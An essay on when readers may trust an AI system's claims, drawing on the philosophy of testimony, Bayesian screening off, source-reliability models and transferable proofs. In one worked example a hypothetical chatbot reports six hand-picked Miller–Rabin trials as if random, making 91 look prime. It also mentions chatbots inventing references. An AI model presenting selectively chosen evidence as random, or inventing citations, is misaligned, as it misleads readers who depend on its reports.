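# Judging an AI system's claims on their merits, and when checking the reasoning is enough

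## Believing a claim on someone's word and believing it for reasons

Much of what anyone believes, such as their own date of birth or the boiling point of lead, comes from other people. Philosophers call this testimony, and the epistemology of testimony asks when a hearer may believe something because a speaker says so. The other way to come to believe a claim is to examine the reasons for it and find them good. AI systems now produce both claims and reasons, and readers often have little idea how reliable the systems are. The question is how far good reasons can make up for this uncertainty.

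Suppose a reader asks a chatbot whether 8,051 is prime. If the chatbot answers only "8,051 is not prime", it is right, but the reader can't easily confirm it. Someone testing the primes in order by hand would rule out twenty-two of them before reaching one that divides 8,051. Most readers won't do this, so they either take the chatbot's word or leave the question open. If the chatbot instead answers "8,051 = 83 × 97", the reader can check the multiplication by subtracting 3 × 83, which is 249, from 100 × 83, which is 8,300. The result is 8,051. Since a product of two smaller whole numbers isn't prime, the reader can confirm the answer without knowing whether the chatbot is good at arithmetic.

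Testimony is a statement offered to others as true, which they may believe because the speaker says so. Computer scientist Robin Hill points out in Communications of the ACM that it includes any act of telling, spoken or written, not only what witnesses say in court. Justification is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold, rather than a lucky guess. A source's reliability is the share of its claims, on a stated kind of question, that are true. The kind of question matters because a chatbot could be right about nearly every capital city and still get half its legal citations wrong.

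A reader can judge a claim by up to three things: the source's word, meaning the bare fact that the source made the claim; the reasons given for it, such as the two factors of 8,051; and the source's record, meaning how its earlier claims turned out when somebody checked them. Suppose the reader once asked the chatbot 200 questions about primes, checked each answer against a table and found 190 right. That record gives the chatbot's word some weight the next time. But the record doesn't include 8,051, and it is very little evidence of how the chatbot does on case law.

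Believing a claim for reasons is harder to separate from believing it on someone's word than the factorisation example suggests. A chatbot that recommends a drug because "a trial of 4,000 patients found fewer strokes" has given a reason, but the reader has only the chatbot's word that the trial took place. The factorisation is unusual because anyone who can multiply can check every part of it.

### How much a hearer needs before taking someone's word

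Reductionists about testimony hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable before believing them, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. They are called reductionists because they think any support testimony gives must reduce to support from perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces the view to David Hume in the eighteenth century and counts the Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Fricker among its present defenders. Their best argument is that dropping the requirement would permit gullibility. Someone who came across a random blog could believe whatever it said, as long as they had no particular reason to doubt it, and that seems irresponsible.

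It is hard to say what the positive reasons must show. If they must show that testimony in general is reliable, hardly anyone has them. To check Alice's word one asks Bill, to check Bill's one asks Carly, and eventually one has to rely on Alice again. C. A. J. Coady raised this objection and a simpler one, that nobody has personally confirmed enough history or medicine to know how often people are right about them. Fricker added that "testimony in general" is not one thing. People are very good witnesses to their own taste in music and much worse on politics. The reliability of a chatbot that answers questions on everything also varies by subject. Most of the interest is therefore in a local version, on which the hearer needs reasons to think this speaker reliable on this occasion. Small children are a problem for this version, because they learn from their parents long before they could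 check their parents' reliability. So is a traveller who asks a stranger the way to the hotel and seems right to believe the answer. Tim Kenyon, defending the local version, replies that even when the speaker is a stranger, the context gives the hearer information.

Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a speaker by default, unless there is reason for doubt. The encyclopedia traces this view to Thomas Reid, and its modern defenders include Coady and Tyler Burge. Reid compared testimony with the senses. He argued that people trust their eyes without first establishing that their eyes are reliable, and that whatever entitles them to do so has a counterpart for testimony. People are disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and they have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Burge also thinks that the hearer inherits the speaker's evidence. If a mathematician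 proves a theorem and tells a friend that it is true, then on this account the friend's belief rests on the proof, even though the friend has never seen it.

Gullibility is a problem here too, and Jennifer Lackey's example shows it most forcefully. Aliens drop a notebook written in what appears to be English. According to the notebook, hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. Whoever finds it has no particular reason to doubt this account, but it would still be odd to believe it.

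Some non-reductionists answer that the default right belongs only to hearers who are on the lookout for signs of trouble. How much good would that do with an AI system? Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, works it out in a deliberately simple model. Let *a* be the probability that what the system outputs is true, and *b* the probability that the reader sorts it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a belief the reader ends up with is true is

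*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.9 this is 0.54/0.58, or about 93%, so a reader who is good at telling true claims from false ones can form mostly true beliefs even from a poor source. But the improvement depends entirely on the reader. If *b* is 0.6, the figure drops to 69%, and if *b* is 0.5, no better than a coin toss, it is 60%, the same as the system's own accuracy. Iizuka doesn't claim that readers are good at this filtering. An AI system's false claims may lack the signs that give people away, and a reader who half-consciously treats the program as a person may be watching for the wrong signs.

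Lackey's own view takes something from each side. The hearer needs some positive reasons, but only enough that relying on the speaker isn't irrational, and the speaker must actually be reliable. This view is attractive because a child can meet the weak requirement on the hearer, while the finder of the notebook can't. The condition on the speaker is harder to accept, because the hearer may have no way of telling whether it holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that opponents use against a neighbouring theory, which also makes justification depend on the speaker's actual reliability. Rebecca, who is reliable, reports heavy traffic on one road, while Umar, who isn't, reports that another is clear. The hearer has no reason to prefer either of them. The theory implies that the hearer is justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar, which is strange, and Lackey's view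 seems to imply the same.

### A source about which nothing is known

A reader may get a claim they can't check from a chatbot they know nothing about. A reductionist would have the reader withhold belief, while a non-reductionist would allow belief unless there is a reason against it. For Lackey, the chatbot is like the notebook, and even high reliability doesn't justify belief until the reader has at least a slight reason to rely on it.

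These verdicts probably differ less in practice than in theory. A reader who has heard that chatbots sometimes invent references already has a reason for doubt, so a non-reductionist will also want some evidence that this chatbot is reliable on this question. And almost every reader knows something relevant, though it usually doesn't quite fit the case. They may know how the system does on average, how last year's version did, or how it did on questions unlike the one at hand.

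The three camps have nothing to disagree about when the claim is 8,051 = 83 × 97. A reader who has done the multiplication isn't taking anyone's word for it, so a theory of when to take people's word doesn't apply.

### The genetic fallacy

It follows that someone who waves the factorisation away because a chatbot produced it has made a mistake. This is an instance of the genetic fallacy, which is to judge a claim by its origin where the origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true. "That can't be right, a machine came up with it" is a pure case when the thing in question is a sum the speaker could do. So is the reverse, accepting 8,051 = 83 × 93 because a celebrated system produced it. (The product is 7,719.)

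A reader should sometimes consider where a claim comes from. When a chatbot says only that 8,051 is not prime, the source is nearly all the evidence the reader has. The reader should be less confident if the chatbot has been wrong on four in ten such questions than if it has been wrong on one in a hundred, and this reasoning is not fallacious. The source is relevant only if it adds to the reader's other evidence. Once the reader has multiplied the factors and got 8,051, it adds nothing, and philosophers would say that the product "screens off" the source.

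Many cases lie in between. A reader may have followed thirty pages of a forty-page argument, or all forty while tired. The argument's origin still matters for the unread pages and for any mistakes the reader may have missed, so the fact that an AI system wrote it can be a decent reason to read more slowly and be less confident in the conclusion. It would be a reason to think the conclusion *false* only if such systems did worse than chance on questions of that kind.

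### Whether AI systems testify

The definition of testimony above includes the word "offered", and it's not clear that a chatbot offers anything. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind the usual view that machines can't testify: a testifier must intend to tell, must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something one can trust and not merely rely on. A chatbot might well satisfy one clause of Lackey's definition of testimony, which requires only that the hearer reasonably take an act of communication as conveying the information. But elsewhere she reserves testimony for persons. Fricker (2023), in *Real and Fake Testimony*, a talk given at Oxford, called the AI version fake. Freiman reports that Fricker had earlier applied the same label to automated train announcements,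 while granting that a passenger who discovers that the voice is automated keeps the same grounds for believing it. That concession seems obviously right, and it makes it harder to argue that the label settles what to believe.

Whether a machine can testify may also depend on whether it can be insincere. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) recounts Bernard Williams's 1973 argument that it can't, because a machine whose output departs from its inner state has broken down, whereas a person who lies has not. Billy Wheeler reaches the opposite conclusion. He holds that anything able to deceive or withhold information according to the situation can testify, and he thinks some machines qualify. Iizuka doubted in 2023 that ChatGPT was one of them, but that judgement concerns the systems of that year.

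Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, take the argument from responsibility furthest. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they hold that to assert something is to commit oneself to defending it. On their view, machines assert nothing because they can't be answerable in this way, and their outputs give no reason for belief until a person vouches for them. They compare machines to Brandom's parrot, which reliably squawks "That is red" at red things. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as from the reading on an instrument, but the parrot hasn't claimed anything. This may be right about assertion, but anyone can still check the factorisation, just as they could if a parrot had squawked "83 times 97". On Sparrow and Flenady's own account, a reader who does the multiplication and then asserts the result has taken responsibility for it.

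Several positions stop short of denying outright that machines can testify. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) use the term "quasi-testimony" for the view that devices can assert or testify under some conditions, though differently from humans. One difference they list is that machine assertion is scripted in advance and confined to a context. This no longer holds for chatbots, which can discuss tax and then poetry in the same conversation. Álvarez and Espinosa reject the notion of quasi-testimony because, they argue, testimony makes sense only within human social norms, under which speakers caught in a falsehood lose standing, and chatbots have no such standing.

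A reader can instead treat the system as an instrument, like a thermometer. On Ernest Sosa's account, which Iizuka discusses, an instrument gives justification only if it is reliable in the situation and the user has some non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as repeated good results. Iizuka answers the objection that thermometers don't produce sentences by looking at how the reader uses the output. A reader who takes "8,051 is not prime" at face value is treating the chatbot as a testifier. One who takes it as a sign of something else is treating it as an instrument. The second use fits Hill's suggestion in Communications of the ACM that a chatbot's response shows what a lot of people say on a topic, which is useful to know but doesn't establish whether they are right.

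Others accept AI output as testimony, or something close to it. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) models AI systems as testifiers because they often do the work of experts and advisers, and people have to choose between them in much the same way. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people already treat chatbots as informants about facts while dismissing what they output about their own inner states. This describes a habit, which may be a bad one. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, emphasize whether a system reliably tracks the truth, regardless of any intentions it may have. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, suspects that much of the disagreement is about what asserting requires, and that machine outputs meet different requirements to different degrees.

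Whether an AI system testifies in the full sense matters to a reader mainly because it affects whether the reader can believe its claims by default. If it does testify, non-reductionists can give its claims the same presumption of truth they give people's. If it doesn't, they need a new argument for that presumption. Reid's argument isn't enough on its own, since it appeals to dispositions that human beings have by nature. Reductionists want evidence of reliability either way.

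On the assurance view of testimony, a speaker who tells someone something thereby guarantees it, and the guarantee is itself a reason to believe it. Lackey replies by imagining an eavesdropper who overhears the remark and knows as much about the speaker as the person addressed. The speaker has guaranteed nothing to her, yet she seems just as well placed to believe the remark. If that is right, the lack of a guarantee is in itself a rather small loss for a chatbot's reader. Responsibility can still matter as evidence, because people who will face consequences for a falsehood have a motive to avoid one. With an AI system, any such motive belongs to the people and companies behind it, and a reader would have to find out what they stand to lose and whether that motive has made the system any more accurate on the kind of question at hand.

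*Correction to the paragraph on Fricker's train announcements: its last sentence should read "That concession seems right, and it is awkward for anyone who thinks that the label settles what to believe."*

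## The argument that good reasons make their source irrelevant

If a chatbot says that 8,051 is 83 times 97, a reader who does the multiplication doesn't need to know anything about the chatbot to judge the answer. The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that something similar holds for good arguments in general. His essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*, now on the site Read the Sequences, doesn't discuss chatbots. But if he is right, someone who has a persuasive answer from a system of unknown quality can stop worrying about the system and study the answer.

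In the essay, a listener called Arthur hears surprising claims from four speakers. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes, each make a claim about rocks without explaining it. Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. David and Ernie make claims about physics and explain them. David's explanation is detailed and has references, while Ernie's relies on several leaps of faith, and each insists that he can't explain his claim any better. Arthur thinks David's claim is 90% likely to be true and Ernie's 10%.

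Up to this point, a good reputation and a good argument seem equally valuable. Then Arthur asks Barry and Charles for their full technical cases, which turn out to be equally good, and the references check out. He asks David and Ernie for their credentials, which are about equal too, whether strong or weak. Barry now has at most a small advantage over Charles, but David still has a large one over Ernie. The argument is still worth hearing after Arthur knows who is speaking, but once he fully knows the argument, he has little left to learn from the speaker's identity.

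### Screening off

Probability theory can represent this difference, but not with Arthur's percentages alone. If one fact by itself makes a claim 90% likely and another by itself makes it 9% likely, the claim's probability given both facts depends on how they are related. In Yudkowsky's example, a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is night should not change that estimate, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler.

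In general, A screens off B from H when, once someone knows A, learning B does not change the probability of H. Here the sprinkler screens off the night from the slippery pavement. Yudkowsky proposes a chain of the same shape for arguments and experts. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts come across these arguments and change their minds accordingly ("In theory!", he adds). An expert's belief is evidence for a claim because it is a sign that a good argument exists. A person who already has the argument doesn't need the sign, so

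P(H | argument, expert) = P(H | argument).

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 claims are true, and that a strong argument exists with probability 0.8 for a true claim and 0.1 for a false one. Then 400 true claims and 50 false ones have a strong argument. An expert endorses a claim with probability 0.9 if it has a strong argument and 0.2 if it doesn't, so she endorses 360 + 20 = 380 true claims and 45 + 90 = 135 false ones.

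A reader who knows only that the expert endorses a claim should put its probability at 380/515, or about 74%. A reader who has seen a strong argument for the claim, and knows nothing about the expert, should put it at 400/450, or about 89%. Learning that she endorses the claim then leaves the probability at about 89% (360/405). So does learning that she refuses to endorse it (40/45), because in this model her refusal could only mean that she missed the argument or failed to appreciate it.

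A strong argument can make the source irrelevant and still leave the claim uncertain. One in nine of the claims with a strong argument is false, and no further information about this expert would help a reader find out which. The argument screens off the expert, and not the other way round, because her belief is an imperfect sign of the argument. She misses some strong arguments and accepts some weak ones. If she endorsed exactly those claims that had a strong argument, her endorsement alone would show that a claim was 89% likely to be true, and reading the argument would add nothing.

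Now suppose that the expert knows of counterevidence that the reader lacks. When there is a strong argument, she endorses the claim with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.5 if it is false. Among the 450 claims with a strong argument, she endorses 380 true ones and 25 false ones. The total is 405, the same as before, so someone who merely counted her endorsements would notice no change. But her endorsement now raises the probability to 380/405, or about 94%, and her refusal lowers it to 20/45, or about 44%. (The table assumes that she still endorses 20% of the claims without a strong argument.)

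| What the reader knows | Expert goes only by the argument | Expert also knows counterevidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| The expert endorses the claim | 74% | 78% |
| There is a strong argument | 89% | 89% |
| Strong argument, expert endorses | 89% | 94% |
| Strong argument, expert refuses | 89% | 44% |

The reader has the same argument in both columns. But in the second column, the truth also influences the expert in a way that doesn't go through the argument, so the equation doesn't hold.

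### Three conditions

The source of an argument is completely irrelevant only if the reader can assess every step, the argument is fully stated, and it leaves out nothing relevant. Yudkowsky's essay includes all three conditions, although the last appears only among the concessions near the end.

Arthur has to know enough physics to follow David. Without that knowledge, as Yudkowsky puts it, technical arguments are "just impressive noises", and whether to believe them depends on the speaker again. He also concedes that few arguments reduce to pure mathematics, and that judging an inferential step may take intuitions the listener can't reproduce without thirty years' experience. This is a large concession, because a novice can perfectly understand a claim like "A correlation this strong is unlikely to be due to diet" without having any idea whether it is right. Readers also make mistakes,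 and one who sometimes accepts bad arguments can't assume an argument is sound because it looked sound to them.

The argument has to be stated in full because an expert may have reasons she hasn't given. Yudkowsky says Arthur can ignore Ernie's credentials if he really believes that the argument contains every step Ernie took and all the support he relied on, including any authorities he listened to. But in the story, Arthur has only Ernie's word that it does.

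In a comment on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that people rarely hear a full technical case they are able to follow, and that stated arguments are often only a small part of what convinced the speaker. A doctor who mentions one symptom in support of a diagnosis may have noticed five others. Her patient would be wrong to judge the diagnosis by that symptom alone, because her word is also evidence of the others. Yudkowsky agreed that such full cases are rare, but replied that people who can partly evaluate an argument still tend to defer too much, so relying more on the argument is good advice in general. That may be true for doctors and professors. But a reader can't tell whether a chatbot of unknown reliability has any unstated reasons, or what they are worth, so its stated reasons have to support the claim on their own.

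The table's second column shows what happens when an argument leaves out something relevant. Yudkowsky grants that good authorities are more likely to know about counterevidence, and that they keep this advantage even after we have heard the evidence they considered. He would therefore trust a statement about Bayesian probability slightly more if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if it came from himself, because Jaynes had fifty more years of experience. But he thinks a stronger argument easily outweighs this slight advantage. He gives the example of a small error he found in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority".

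How much an expert's opinion should change a reader's confidence depends on the subject and on whether she accepts the argument. In the table, her agreement adds five points, while her disagreement takes away forty-five. An expert who has seen the argument and still rejects it may well know something the reader doesn't, so the reader would be rash to stay at 89%. Algebra is different because no outside fact could make a correct derivation incorrect. When Jaynes made his mistake, his experience gave him no hidden evidence that could have made him right.

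### Evidence about evidence

In July 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that it matters whether a human or an AI system wrote a philosophical text. He was explaining why he doesn't want AI-written emails about philosophy and why he thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, on the news site Daily Nous, quotes his argument. He says that a paper presents evidence for a view, and the fact that a human expert wrote it is evidence about how good that evidence is. He calls this "evidence about evidence", and thinks the point would hold even if a language model had produced exactly the same text. The name of a good journal works in a similar way, since readers can infer from it that several experts judged the paper by demanding standards.

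Schwitzgebel accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, so he disagrees with Yudkowsky less than the phrase "exactly the same text" suggests. But he argues that readers have limited time and a limited ability to follow details even a little outside their speciality. They need help deciding what to read, how far to trust an author on the details, and how readily to let the author's phrasing and presuppositions influence their own thinking. He believes experts' choice of words reflects things they are sensitive to without knowing it. A human who merely approves a chatbot's draft doesn't add that sensitivity, because it is much easier to agree with a sentence than to write one.

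This is compatible with screening off, since most of it concerns readers who don't yet have the argument or can't assess all of it. Suppose that 40% of papers by established philosophers contain a good argument, that 5% of papers by chatbots do, and that each paper takes three hours to read. On average, a reader will need seven and a half hours to find a good argument among the philosophers' papers and sixty hours among the chatbots'. That is a reason to start with the philosophers, but not a reason to believe a chatbot's good argument any less once the reader has found it and checked every step.

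The size of the gap between the piles is an empirical question, and the answer may change quickly. Schwitzgebel says that human experts "think differently and better" than language models, but the first comment under the Daily Nous article disputed both claims.

Several philosophers replied there that publication could serve as the sign of quality instead. Dale Miller agreed that human authorship is a useful sign when he comes across a random unpublished paper. But he thought publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence of a paper's worth that it no longer matters much whether a human wrote it. A commenter calling himself Marketeer added that AI use weakens the signal from "so-and-so sent me a draft" but not the signal from publication. In the terms of the previous example, publication would screen off authorship. "Grumpy Logician" denied that publication comes close to doing this. Published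 papers vary a great deal in quality, and the author has usually thought about the topic far longer than any referee, so a reader still learns something from a respected name. Miller accepted this about respected names, but pointed out that it gives little reason to prefer an unknown human to an AI system.

Miller's reply seems right for readers of journals, but it helps the journals themselves less, because they can't use publication as evidence while deciding what to publish. But referees are supposed to know the field and read the whole paper closely, so they come closer than most readers to meeting the three conditions, and authorship should matter less to them than to someone skimming a list of titles. They may also count authorship twice, first as a reason for suspicion and again by finding faults they would have forgiven in another author's paper. About a week later, Daily Nous' *If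 You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) advised referees who suspect illicit AI use to pause their work, because the suspicion might unduly lower their opinion of the paper, and reminded them that they could be wrong about who wrote it.

Matthew Braham, another commenter, gave colleagues an online test of whether they could tell AI-written hotel reviews from human ones, and reported success rates between 53% and 66%. Sam Duncan, who scored 75% while only half paying attention, objected that hotel reviews are short and formulaic. Philosophy papers are probably easier to identify, but a reader who guesses the author and then infers the paper's quality from that guess relies on two doubtful steps.

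Braham objected more directly, asking whether a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, would not be worth reading if an AI system produced it. Kris Rhodes answered that it would, but that the relevant question is whether it is worth reading something a computer *claims* is a solution, to which he said "a hard no". The distinction is a good one, because readers know a proof is correct only after it has been assessed, and when they have many claimed proofs they must first decide which to read.

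In the same discussion, Braham reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The 87-year-old conjecture concerns when functions built from polynomials have inverses of the same kind. Braham said mathematicians had started checking the counterexample. If the report is accurate, Rhodes's hard no was too strong. One reason is that an explicit counterexample is fairly quick to check by calculation. With the 5% success rate imagined above, reducing each check from three hours to one minute cuts the checking time per good result from sixty hours to twenty minutes.

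Kenny Easwaran passed on an anecdote that favours Schwitzgebel. Someone working on AI proofs at OpenAI told him about generating some 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen appeared to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading, partly because the writing was so bad. The account is second-hand, but it illustrates how a paper can be correct and still not be worth reading.

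Patrick Lin thought the comparison with mathematics fails anyway, because philosophical questions usually have no answer that anyone can verify. Braham replied that some do. For example, philosophers can check whether Kant's formulations of the categorical imperative are equivalent (Braham thinks they aren't), or whether a position reduces to the one it was meant to avoid. Both have a point. When philosophers can check the work in this way, it matters little who wrote it, much as in mathematics. When they must instead judge whether a premise is plausible or a distinction illuminating, they rely more on their sense of whether the author has thought it through.

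A commenter using the name Meme described a subtler way in which readers depend on the source. When he read a difficult passage by Claude, he had no confidence that it made sense, or therefore that it was worth struggling with. This made him realise how much he had always trusted human authors to be coherent. Such trust comes before any assessment of the steps, because a reader who gives up on a hard paragraph never finds out whether it was sound. With an unknown system, readers will sometimes struggle through a passage that makes no sense and sometimes give up on a good argument.

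### Reported evidence and its ceiling

Many arguments rest partly on facts that the reader can't see, like the drug trial for which the reader had only the chatbot's word. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, worked out how the reliability of a source should affect the force of what it reports. They treat a source as either reliable or not, and the reader as unsure which. The probability of getting the report if the claim is true is then

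P(report | H) = P(report | H, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | H, unreliable) × P(unreliable),

and a matching formula applies if the claim is false. The reader puts both into Bayes' theorem.

Suppose that an unreliable source has a 50% chance of giving the report whether or not the claim is true. Suppose also that the evidence would be conclusive if real, so a reliable source reports it exactly when the claim is true. If the reader thinks the source is reliable with probability *r* and starts with 50% confidence in the claim, their confidence after the report is (1 + *r*)/2. For *r* = 0.6 this is 80%, the figure that Oaksford and Hahn (2013) give in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*. No report from this source can raise the reader's confidence further, however impressive the trial it describes. To become more confident, the reader needs access to the evidence that doesn't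 depend on the source, which Arthur got by looking up the references.

Below the ceiling, the effects of content and source multiply. If a reader is 90% sure that a source is reliable, replacing evidence that points the right way 80% of the time with evidence that does so 99% of the time raises belief from 77% to 94%. If the reader is only 20% sure, the same improvement raises belief only from 56% to 60%.

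Hahn and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether people reason this way. In one, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues in which one person tries to convince another of something, such as that a drug is safe. The evidence was either one experiment or fifty experiments that found no side effects, and the speaker had read about it either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced the listener should be. Stronger evidence and the better source each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects.

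In the other, 120 undergraduates rated their own belief that an energy drink would give them energy, before and after reading a message from either a consumer watchdog or a junk email. When the message consisted of praise from athletes, the watchdog's version changed their beliefs significantly more. The source made no significant difference when the message described ingredients and repeated scientific tests, or when it said little more than that the bubbles tingle. The result for the scientific tests is not clear evidence of argument screening off authority, because the students had no way of checking that the tests took place, and mentioning tests doesn't make a junk email more trustworthy. With 20 students in each group, the experiment may also have missed a real difference. Hahn and colleagues regard the results as compatible with their model, which predicts that the source will matter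 less when the evidence is very strong or very weak.

In the model, a report can also change how reliable the reader thinks the source is. Yudkowsky's essay compares this to rolling two dice. Knowing one result doesn't help predict the other until someone announces that the sum is 7, after which a six on the first die means a one on the second. Similarly, the truth of a claim and the reliability of its source may be unrelated until the source makes the claim. If the source then reports something the reader finds absurd, the reader should think the claim somewhat more likely than before and the source less reliable. Hahn and colleagues note that a report can also make the source seem more reliable, as when a new acquaintance argues so thoroughly that one takes them for an expert.

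### When an attack on the source is reasonable

An ad hominem argument attacks the person who makes a claim instead of the claim. Textbooks traditionally list it as a fallacy, but Oaksford and Hahn give an example in which it seems sensible: a woman suggests investing in her company, and someone else points out that she is a sociopath. They contrast this with an attack that seems worthless, in which a doctor advises a patient to stop smoking and someone objects that the doctor smokes.

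They explain the difference by what the listener already believes. The investor starts out 50% confident in the claim. Assuming the speaker is almost certainly reliable, his confidence rises to 99.5%, then falls to 75% when he learns that she has only an even chance of being reliable. The patient is already 80% confident that she should give up smoking. The doctor's advice raises her confidence to 99.9%, and the same doubt about the doctor's reliability lowers it only to 92%. She has plenty of other evidence about smoking, while the investor has very little besides the speaker's word.

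This explanation is incomplete, because the quality of an ad hominem also depends on whether the accusation bears on the person's reliability about the matter in question. Oaksford and Hahn assume the same loss of reliability in both cases, so on their account a patient who knew nothing about smoking would lose as much confidence as the investor. But a doctor who smokes may be weak-willed without being ignorant about lungs.

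The calculation shows that if such an attack convinces the listener that the source's word is worth nothing, the listener's belief returns to where it was before the source spoke. It falls further only if the source does worse than chance. "He knows nothing about cars" can therefore be a reason to ignore what he says about Fords, but not a reason to think that Fords are bad.

Oaksford and Hahn tested their account on 32 undergraduates, who read dialogues in which one person attacked the source of another's opinion. On average, the students put the listener's belief at 50% before the attack and 37% after it. The model accounted for 96% of the variation in the results, which is less impressive than it sounds because they had adjusted four starting values by hand to fit eight averages. They also found no overall difference between attacks on someone's character, on their circumstances and on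 their failure to follow their own advice. According to a rival theory, such attacks are fallacious because they break the rules of discussion by stopping people from putting forward a view. The students' ratings of how convinced the listener should be gave little sign of following those rules, though the theory could still be a good account of fair debate.

Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it!*, studied the argument that a proposal is bad because Hitler favoured it. On a Bayesian view, his support is good evidence against a proposal only to the extent that he was more likely to favour bad proposals of that kind than good ones. In three experiments, people's judgements of the argument varied with the probabilities the theory treats as relevant. The researchers based their predictions on probabilities the participants had stated, so they had no free values to adjust, which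 makes this test more demanding than the one with 32 students.

"An AI wrote that" is the same general kind of ad hominem, and how much it should count depends on what the reader has taken on trust. Suppose a chatbot argues for changing someone's pension plan using a page of arithmetic, which the reader has redone, and two tax rules, which the reader hasn't looked up. Learning that the chatbot often gets tax law wrong should make the reader much less confident in the two rules, and so in the recommendation, but it is no reason to redo the arithmetic.

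## Proofs that need no trust in their author

A mathematical proof comes closer than almost any other argument to meeting the three conditions under which its source is irrelevant. If readers can judge any of an AI system's claims on their merits, they should be able to judge its proofs that way.

Easwaran, the philosopher who passed on the anecdote about OpenAI's mathematical papers, named this property in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009). Easwaran called a proof transferable if a relevant expert will become convinced of its conclusion just by considering each of its steps. She has to believe the premises already and see for herself that each step follows. She doesn't have to take the author's word for anything, and it doesn't matter how the author came up with the steps.

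A transferable proof can have gaps. Mathematicians often write "it is easy to see that", which is fine as long as experts can see the gap and still be convinced. A proof can also be too long for one person to follow. The classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians completed around 1980, takes up about 10,000 pages across hundreds of papers and books, and nobody has followed all of it. Every reader takes some steps on trust, but anyone with the right training could check any one of them.

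Being able to read an AI-written proof is very different from having read it. Transferability means that readers can check the proof themselves instead of trusting its author. A reader who leaves the checking to a colleague no longer needs to trust the author, but does need to trust the colleague.

### Random trials

Easwaran was answering Don Fallis, who had argued that mathematicians have no good reason to reject "probabilistic proofs". Mathematicians publish enormous proofs that almost certainly contain some invalid steps, yet they refuse to accept a test as a proof even when anyone can reduce its chance of error to below one in a billion.

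The main example is the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large odd number *N* is prime. The tester picks a random number between 2 and *N* − 2 and does a quick calculation with it. Every pick passes if *N* is prime, but at most a quarter of the possible picks pass if *N* is composite, meaning a product of smaller numbers. The probability that a composite number passes with 20 independent picks is therefore at most 1/4²⁰, or about 1 in 10¹².

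This is not yet the probability that a number which has passed is composite. By Bayes' theorem, after *k* passes,

P(composite | passes) ≤ (1/4ᵏ) × P(composite)/P(prime).

About one in 690 numbers with 300 digits is prime. Even so, after a random one passes the test 20 times, the probability that it is composite is below one in a billion.

Suppose a chatbot claims that 91, which is 7 × 13, is prime. It reports six trials, with the picks 9, 10, 12, 16, 17 and 22, and says that all of them passed. A pick passes if its 45th power leaves a remainder of 1 or 90 when divided by 91. A reader who repeats the six calculations will find that they are all correct. If the picks were random, a composite number would pass all six trials at most once in 4,096 attempts. But 16 of the 88 possible picks pass for 91, and the chatbot has listed six of them.

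Every step the reader can check is right, but the conclusion is false. The argument depends on the picks having been random, which no calculation with the picks can establish. Someone who runs an honest test knows how she chose the picks, but her readers have to take her word for it. This is why Easwaran holds that the test isn't transferable.

He considers whether everyone could agree on a fixed list of picks, such as successive digits of π. This would stop the author from choosing picks to suit the number. But an author who needs only *some* prime from a large set could still search the set for a composite number that passes with those picks.

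Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replied that readers don't need the author's list of numbers. When an author writes that 2^6,972,593 − 1 is prime, as readers can confirm with Miller–Rabin, she gives them a claim and a method for checking it. The numbers she picked herself are a historical detail, like an earlier proof she had of some lemma. Readers can pick as many numbers of their own as they like and become convinced without relying on her. Jackson adds that ordinary proofs also leave readers to supply some steps. If a proof includes "since 3/10 < 4/13", one reader will cross-multiply and another will compare decimals.

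Easwaran had anticipated this. A reader who makes fresh picks goes through different steps, so in his view the reader has reproduced the author's result, as one might repeat an experiment, but hasn't received the author's proof. That may be the right way to use the word "proof". But someone who only wants to know whether a chatbot's number is prime can follow Jackson. Twenty trials with picks from the reader's own computer are enough for practical purposes, and the reader can discard the chatbot's list. A reader who wants to spot-check a chatbot's references should likewise choose which ones to look up.

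Fallis accepts that mathematicians' aims as a community matter, as well as their individual aims, but he still denies that transferability serves those aims well enough to explain a complete ban on probabilistic proofs. Easwaran's position is similar. He points out that experimental science works without transferability, because readers of a paper have to believe that the experiment took place, and he leaves open whether mathematicians should one day accept arguments that are easy to replicate.

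### Accepted proofs that contain mistakes

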